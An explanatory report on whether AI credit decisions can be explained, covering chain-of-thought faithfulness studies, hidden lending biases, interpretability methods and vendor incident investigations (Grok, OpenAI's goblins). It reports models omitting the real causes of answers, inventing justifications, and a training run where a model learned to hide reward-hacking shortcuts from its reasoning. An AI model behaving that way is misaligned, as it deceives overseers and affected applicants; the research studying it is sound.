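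One objection to readable models is commercial. A vendor can hardly charge for each use of a very short rule, which Rudin considers the biggest obstacle. She suggests paying developers a lump sum instead. Another objection is that a readable model isn't automatically easy to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that readable models weren't inherently more explainable. The worked case supports this second finding to some extent, since people could still argue about which factor mattered more even though the formula is readable.

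The accuracy comparisons also assume that someone has already turned the applicant's situation into a table. Banks use language models largely because these models can process statements and letters that don't fit into a table. A bank could have a language model extract the income, debts and missed payments, then use a readable score to make the recommendation. This would lose any useful information the table leaves out, and the extraction would still depend on a neural network. But the applicant could check an extracted income of €2,900 against their payslips, and if it was wrong, anyone could calculate how the correct figure would have changed the result.

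## Can a model's own stated reasons serve as the explanation?

A language model can write out its own reasons for refusing a loan, and these may be true but incomplete. When researchers change a fact and the decision changes with it, the model's stated reasons often don't mention that fact. They are still the easiest explanation for a vendor to offer, because nobody has to list the factors in a forty-page file or rerun the case, and the applicant gets ordinary sentences about their own finances.

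### Reasons before the answer and reasons on request

Many current models write intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer. In the loan case, for example, the model noted an income of €2,900, which may have affected its answer.

An explanation that the bank requests the next day can't have affected the refusal. The software gives the model the file, the refusal and the question, and the model writes a likely reply. That reply need not match the calculations that produced the refusal. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models justify a stated decision about a person, then justify the opposite decision about the same person. The models produced all but four of the opposite justifications, and those four were missing because of technical errors. A bank could probably get a fluent reason for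 refusing almost anyone this way.

The loan system's two sentences about high debts come after the 58% estimate, so they can't have influenced it, but they come before the word "refuse" and may have influenced that.

A vendor also can't rely on the model's account of what would have changed the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models could not reliably name the smallest change that would reverse their answer. The changes they proposed were too large or didn't reverse the answer. If the model writes that repayments €150 lower would have led to an approval, the vendor still has to rerun the application with the lower repayments to check.

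### The hint test

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the text:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint as a basis for the answer.

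Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more faithful.

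Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
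|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The expert hint is the most relevant to lending. If a senior colleague's remark in the applicant's file changed the model's recommendation, and the same rate applied, the model's stated reasoning would omit the remark nearly half the time.

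These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its result in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A vendor that advertises a faithfulness score should report which hints it used and how it judged the responses.

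Final answers also leave out much of the useful information in the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A vendor that passes on only the final answer may be discarding the more informative text.

### The same debts, judged differently

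Arcuschin and colleagues tested real-world factors instead of artificial hints, in tasks that included loan approval. They took 2,500 synthetic loan applications and had a language model suggest factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, they made pairs of applications that differed, as far as possible, only in that factor. They reported a factor as an unmentioned bias if it significantly shifted approvals but the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

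All seven models they tested, most of them released in 2025, had at least one such bias in lending. Five approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. Two favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

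Two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 had identical finances and differed only in a single sentence about religion. The reasoning for the refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. A loan officer who read only the refusal would find nothing wrong with it, since the ratio was correct and high debt is a normal reason to refuse a loan. The officer would have to compare the two responses to see that something else decided the case.

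The alterations may have changed more than the intended fact. A first name, for instance, can suggest age or class as well as sex. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model screen out flawed pairs, but they acknowledge that some probably got through. The direction of each bias is therefore less certain than the finding that the reasoning left out something that mattered.

Mentioning a factor doesn't show whether the model used it either. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds in its reasoning, then dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The background may indeed have had no effect on the decision, but the bank can't know without changing it and running the application again.

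Models trained to reason may explain their answers somewhat more faithfully. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they were significantly more likely than other models to mention planted hints that had influenced their answers. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a related model without that training, they found the same number of unmentioned lending biases in both. The advantage with planted hints may therefore not carry over to ordinary loan files.

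### Do some groups get worse explanations?

A bank could make equally fair decisions about two groups and still explain them unequally. Veldanda's experiment, published in May 2026, tested for this with 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each prompt stated a decision and asked the model to explain it after the fact. The prompts in each pair differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group.

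In the paper's main result, explanations differed significantly between groups on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Veldanda measured the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so differences in favour of one group could not cancel out those in favour of the other. Explanations for two people from the same group would also differ somewhat, and the experiment did not compare explanations within a group.

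The directional results are more informative. Explanations for women averaged 17.3 more words and 1.25 more distinct reasons than those for men. Explanations for people with Muslim names contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. Veldanda found no significant difference in length, tone or number of reasons by race or age.

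The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B but only 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. The set-up may have caused some of this difference, because Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens and removed any separate reasoning before measuring them. If the reasoning used most of the limit, little room remained for the explanation.

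Telling the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. A bank that wants to give every refused applicant the same level of detail would do better with a fixed form than with such an instruction.

### What happens when training rewards presentable reasons

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in one of Google's training runs. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

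*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, wording related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

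A model can avoid such a penalty if it stops taking shortcuts or if it only stops writing about them, and the second may be easier to learn. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A legal duty to give presentable reasons could lead a vendor to train a model to conceal its reasons, even if no one intends to deceive. Suppose the vendor's compliance staff rate the reasons a bank's loan model gives and mark down any that mention an applicant's postcode. If the vendor trains the model on those ratings, it will mention postcodes less often. The model might also stop using postcodes in its decisions, but the ratings don't test for that. If it still uses them, the bank would be less likely to find out, because its records would contain fewer references to postcodes.

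Vendors have a motive to do this. Reasoning that speculates about an applicant's ethnicity, as Grok's did, would look terrible in a discrimination case even if it didn't affect the decision. One small training run can't show how strong the effect would be in lending, but it is a good reason to keep the reasoning out of any training that rewards acceptable explanations. A vendor that wants to improve its letters to applicants can train a separate program to write them.

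### Why written reasoning is still useful

The failures above are mostly omissions, and an incomplete account can still contain real information, most likely when the model couldn't have reached the answer without writing out the steps. A model might judge a short, simple application without writing anything out, but combining income from three bank statements with a list of debts is harder. If the written steps contain the figures used in that calculation, changing those figures should change the result.

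Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by checking whether the answer depends on each written step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary to the answer on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on a set of medical questions. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% were necessary.

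Even when a step is necessary, other factors can influence the output. The refusal could depend on the notes on income while the applicant's religion affects how the model weighs the resulting ratio. The income figure is therefore better evidence than the sentence that calls the debts too high. Researchers are also developing ways to compare written reasoning with a model's internal computation, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

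Written reasoning also gives investigators ideas about what to test. Attribution methods are less useful for this when there are forty pages of text. A misread salary is easy to spot in the notes, and investigators of AI incidents look for similar clues in reasoning transcripts.

This evidence may become scarcer. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors asked developers to measure and report such changes. Under the EU's code of practice, such a report goes to the AI Office, so it doesn't help a bank that needs the reasoning behind one refusal. A vendor that rents its model from another company should therefore check and record whether it receives the full reasoning, a summary or nothing.

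### What the reasoning can prove in the credit file

The bank can use the model's text as evidence of what the model wrote, and as a list of possible causes to test. Most statements to the applicant need more support:

| Statement | Is the model's text enough? | What the vendor should add |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a net income of €2,900 | Yes, if the figure is in the stored notes and the calculation | A check against the bank statements |
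| High debts contributed to the refusal | No | Reruns with lower debts |
| Repayments €150 lower would have led to approval | No | Reruns with exactly that change |
| Age played no part | No | Many pairs of applications that differ only in age |

To use invented figures, the file could record that the model's reasoning mentioned high debts and that 40 of 100 reruns of the unchanged application ended in approval, compared with 82 of 100 when monthly repayments were reduced from €1,240 to €1,090. Results like these would support telling the applicant that high debts were a main reason for the refusal, but they would not show that debts were the only reason.

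The original reasoning should stay in the file unedited, with a note saying whether the model wrote it before or after the recommendation. Any explanation requested later should be recorded with its date and the version of the model that produced it, because the vendor may have replaced the model since the refusal.

Without such tests, the bank can't tell whether the model's two sentences about high debts meet the EU and US requirement that the reasons given to the applicant be true.

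## Can interpretability research show the internal cause of an output?

Researchers can sometimes show that something a language model represents internally affected a particular output, but they can't yet fully explain how the model produced it. They study activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Activations differ from input to input, unlike the weights. They are also always part of the computation, whereas a model's written reasons may not be. However, activations aren't labeled with what they represent, and each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, produces 3,584 of them for every token.

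### From activations to a graph

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and neurons then process the information at each token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as "missed payment". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) says this is likely because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

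Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activations as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature here is a pattern inside the network, not a fact in the applicant's file. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. They call it a Texas feature if those texts are all about Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trace the features behind one output in five steps:

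1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons that consists of features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, had 30 million features.
2. They run the model on one prompt and record the active features. They add correction terms, called error nodes, for everything the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows show the contributions.
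4. They remove the parts with little influence and group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Until someone tests the graph on the original model, it is a hypothesis. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement without error nodes predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

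### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

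In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

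The swap is strong evidence that the Texas representation mattered, because the answer changed to the specific one predicted from the graph. A vendor could try the same test on a loan refusal by replacing the features for a missed payment with those for a clean record.

Examining a model's internals can also show that its written explanation is false. In another example, the model worked backwards from a suggested answer to a maths problem, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. Someone who read only the written steps would have taken them for a real calculation.

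### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They write that even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It takes as given that the model moved information from one token to another, without explaining why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in what year World War II ended and offered three dates. Claude correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had determined that 1945 was right. A graph of the loan refusal might similarly lead back to one paragraph in forty pages without showing why the model relied on that paragraph rather than the others.

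Error nodes hide other causes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling, it refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal back past the scrambled words because almost everything in the graph there was an error node. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output through features back to the input.

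The graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive feature can determine the output. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why Claude invented an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive. A model could likewise refuse a loan because nothing activated its feature for stable employment.

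Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs for popular open-weight models, so a vendor that runs one of these models could try the method. A specialist would still need considerable time to interpret the result.

### Translating activations into sentences

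*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces ordinary English instead of a graph. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the original.

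The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching edits, such as changing carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough,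 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

The descriptions have also provided useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

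But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims are more reliable if they recur across neighbouring tokens. That may be good enough for an engineer looking for ideas, but not for a credit file, where a late payment could be described as a bankruptcy.

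### Does a good score mean a true description?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the model that writes the descriptions always writes "income" for debt and "debt" for income, and the model that reads them swaps the words back. The rebuilt activations would be the same, and so would the score, but a loan officer reading the descriptions would mistake debt for income and income for debt.

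Denamganaï therefore tested the descriptions directly. For each of almost 100 conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and then edited each one into eight false versions by changing one or two details. Another model, the judge, used the description of a single activation to try to pick the true version. On Denamganaï's scale, 0% means the judge did no better than with a description from a different conversation, and 100% means it was always right.

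Using the descriptions, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they conveyed the subject but lost most of the details.

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal a cause that can't be determined from the conversation. Some prompts contained a hint that changed the model's answer, as in the hint tests of written reasoning. A probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on activations, could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

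The test used medium-sized models and one activation per conversation, so larger models or more activations might give better results. But this is exactly the kind of question an applicant asks. The file already shows that the applicant missed a payment, and the applicant wants to know whether that caused the refusal.

An alternative is an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such models on questions with known answers, then testing them on information absent from the input text. When Denamganaï gave one the request "Describe this text", the judge's score was 19%. More specific questions might have worked better.

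An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. If an oracle doesn't mention an applicant's age, the model may still have represented it.

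### One small network, 45,543 explanations

Even if an analyst finds a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, another circuit might do so equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

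They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps.

Larger networks had even more explanations. The median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so models that perform many tasks may have fewer explanations for each one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models.

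*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar problem in real, though small, language models. The paper started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions, like the one about Dallas, had an intermediate step. Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about that step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this alone. An analyst who found only one of them might wrongly call it the cause.

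Yavuz also showed that the common check of comparing chosen neurons with random ones can mislead. In a quiz about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the chosen neurons their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. They carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, so they couldn't explain why it chose a specific answer, such as Paris.

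### How well does a circuit match the model?

Analysts could try to choose between circuits by measuring how faithfully each reproduces the model's behaviour, but the score depends on how they measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". To score the circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains.

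The original researchers reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues got very different scores with other reasonable methods. The method that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

The circuit's preference as a percentage of the model's also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's preference is 4 points on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5 ÷ 5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

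How researchers disable a part of the model can change what the circuit has to explain. Setting the part's output to zero removes information that is the same for every sentence, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply it. If researchers instead use average values from similar sentences, that information remains and the circuit only needs the parts that pick the right name.

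Scores also varied widely between individual sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This is the most serious finding for a refused applicant, because a circuit that matches the model on average may be wrong about their case.

### Would two analysts file the same statement?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how these problems would affect a company that used a circuit in its technical documentation under the AI Act. Mahale, who also wrote the twelve logging requirements, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same statement.

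The study used GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary. Mahale listed seven choices that an analyst has to make, took every option from published software, and ran all 15,840 valid combinations. In 8,279 of them, the rule for choosing a circuit's size accepted no circuit. For the other 7,561, a fixed rule turned the circuit into a statement about how large it was and whether most of it lay in early, middle or late layers.

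These statements differed from each other in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour was in early layers and the circuit was "distributed". The next most common (28.5%) was that the behaviour was in late layers and the circuit was "sparse".

Ten analysts, for example, form 45 pairs. If four say "early", three say "middle" and three say "late", then six pairs agree on "early", three on "middle" and three on "late". The other 33 pairs, or 73%, disagree.

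Making everyone use the same option for one of the choices helped surprisingly little:

| Choice | Options | Pairs that still differ once everyone uses the same option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| What to substitute for disabled parts | 7 | 70.1% |
| What the search for a circuit optimises | 6 | 70.2% |
| How strict the cut-off for a circuit is | 3 | 70.7% |
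| Which altered sentences supply substitute values | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the test sentences | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random selection of test sentences | 5 | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers. This is a fairer measure of whether analysts agree on where the behaviour happens, but it still exceeds the 20% limit Mahale set in advance. Random circuits of equal size differed more often, so the search does detect real structure.

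### Mahale's filing criterion

Mahale proposes that a company should file a claim based on a circuit only if:

*π*\* ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *π*\* is the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common claim, and *α* is the share of disagreement that the regulator tolerates. If the regulator tolerates 20% disagreement, at least 80% of analyses have to agree, but in the GPT-2 study 41.1% did.

The company would first list the defensible options for each choice, with a citation for each, and publish the rule for turning circuits into statements. It would then report *π*\*, the rate of disagreement and how many analyses produced no result. The test is practical because the regulator wouldn't have to decide which analyst was right.

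However, the criterion measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something false if their methods share a flaw. A company could also pass by listing few options or by making a claim too vague for anyone to dispute, such as "the model uses information from the input." Vagueness didn't help much in this study, since a statement with only two possible versions still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

The study covers one small model from 2019 and one task, and it has one author. Mahale plans to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, and has published the criteria for success in advance. Another weakness is that cases were lost unevenly, so 52% of the surviving statements came from one of the four performance measures. Real analysts would also tend to choose popular settings, so they might agree more often than random pairs from Mahale's list.

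### Could different circuits describe the same mechanism?

Two circuits that look different but do the same thing might just be different descriptions of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model processes A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

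Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with one type of token also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to use two different mechanisms, and the same tests correctly distinguished them.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study weren't interchangeable. Two of them were either both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

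This is weaker evidence than it seems. About a third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, and the accuracy of Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. A circuit that is right 51% of the time is hardly better than guessing between two names, so comparing such circuits shows little about whether accurate ones share a mechanism. Kappa can also be low when accurate circuits mostly agree. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree on about 90% of sentences but have a kappa of zero.

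But poor circuits don't account for all the disagreement. Even among circuits with 2,000 connections, which is large for this study, the statements differed in 57% of pairs.

Makou and colleagues kept the search method the same and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. When a single method finds different circuits, they probably often describe one mechanism, but nobody has shown this for circuits found by different methods. If one analyst reports "early layers" to a regulator and another reports "late layers", the regulator has a problem even if both analysts found the same mechanism.

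Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the available ones help people predict or control the model. That standard seems right for a single refusal. The bank needs to know whether changing something inside the model would have changed the recommendation, not which circuit is the only true one.

### What could a vendor claim about one refusal?

Suppose the loan vendor runs an open-weight model and finds features for "recent missed payment" that were active on the applicant's file. When the vendor replaces their values with those from similar applicants who have never missed a payment, the probability of "refuse" falls from 60% to 35%. As a check, it changes the same number of random features instead, which lowers the probability only to 59%. As a second check, it uses values from other applicants who did miss a payment, and the probability stays at 60%.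 Repeating the tests with the file reworded gives similar results. These figures are invented.

The vendor could then say that the model's representation of a missed payment raised the probability of refusal by about 25 percentage points in this version and on this file. It couldn't say that this was the only cause, or that only these features could have had this effect.

A vendor couldn't use a graph without any age features to show that age didn't affect the output. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations when used to check a model for safety problems, and the same gaps would affect a check for discrimination.

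Many vendors cannot make even the limited claim. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods require the model's weights and activations, which rules out rented closed models. Many studies also examine only the next token, while the loan system writes pages of notes before making a recommendation. If the system misreads a salary in those notes, a graph of the word "refuse" might not show the error. The findings can also be hard to use. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what developers get today.

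For most facts in a loan file, it is easier to change the fact and run the case again than to look inside the model. Looking inside is more useful when the suspected cause isn't written anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. If a credit model infers an applicant's sex from purchases throughout their bank statements, the vendor has no single line to change. The vendor could instead alter the model's representation of the applicant's sex and check whether the recommendation changes. A change would be evidence that the inference affected the decision, whereas finding the representation would show only that the model had made the inference.

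## What have vendors managed to explain in practice?

AI companies have convincingly explained several patterns of unwanted behaviour in their own models, but have rarely shown why a model gave one particular output. The best-documented cases involve a chatbot's instructions, a reward used in training, and models that attacked real systems during safety tests. These companies had far better access than a credit vendor that rents its model, because they could read the logs and training records and run the model as often as they liked.

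### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI soon said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or say why they did it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor the bot around the clock.

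Outsiders could check only part of xAI's account, because only xAI could see the record of the change. Grok's replies were public, and behavior that appears and disappears within about a day looks much more like the result of a changed prompt than of retraining. *The Guardian* reported that some replies attributed the claims to instructions from Grok's creators. That fits xAI's account, though a model can also invent instructions it never received.

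In July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. On 12 July, four days after the worst of these posts, xAI blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours and had brought back outdated instructions. Its engineers had found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. According to xAI, Grok echoed extremist posts mainly because of instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

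This was a sensible way to look for a cause, but xAI didn't disclose how many posts it reran or how much each line changed the replies. Because xAI had begun publishing its prompts in May, reporters could see that it had recently added, then removed, a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI didn't include that line among those it blamed. The historian Angus Johnston also objected that one of the most widely shared antisemitic replies appeared in a thread with no earlier bigoted post to echo. If he was right, xAI's explanation of the general pattern didn't cover one of its best-known examples.

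xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, which claims too much. An instruction to match a post's tone produces praise of Hitler only if the model will follow it that far. The update explains why the replies began that day, while the model's training presumably helps explain why the update had such an effect.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin"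 by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the goblin mentions came from. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it. If the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

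In the personality's system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world, which explained some of the goblin mentions. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

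This did not explain the goblins in ordinary answers, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The team therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions without the prompt started at a lower level but rose by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce the answers in both settings, so behavior rewarded in one can appear in the other.

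Reusing the model's own answers probably made this worse. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and developers then use those answers as examples for further training. The team found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

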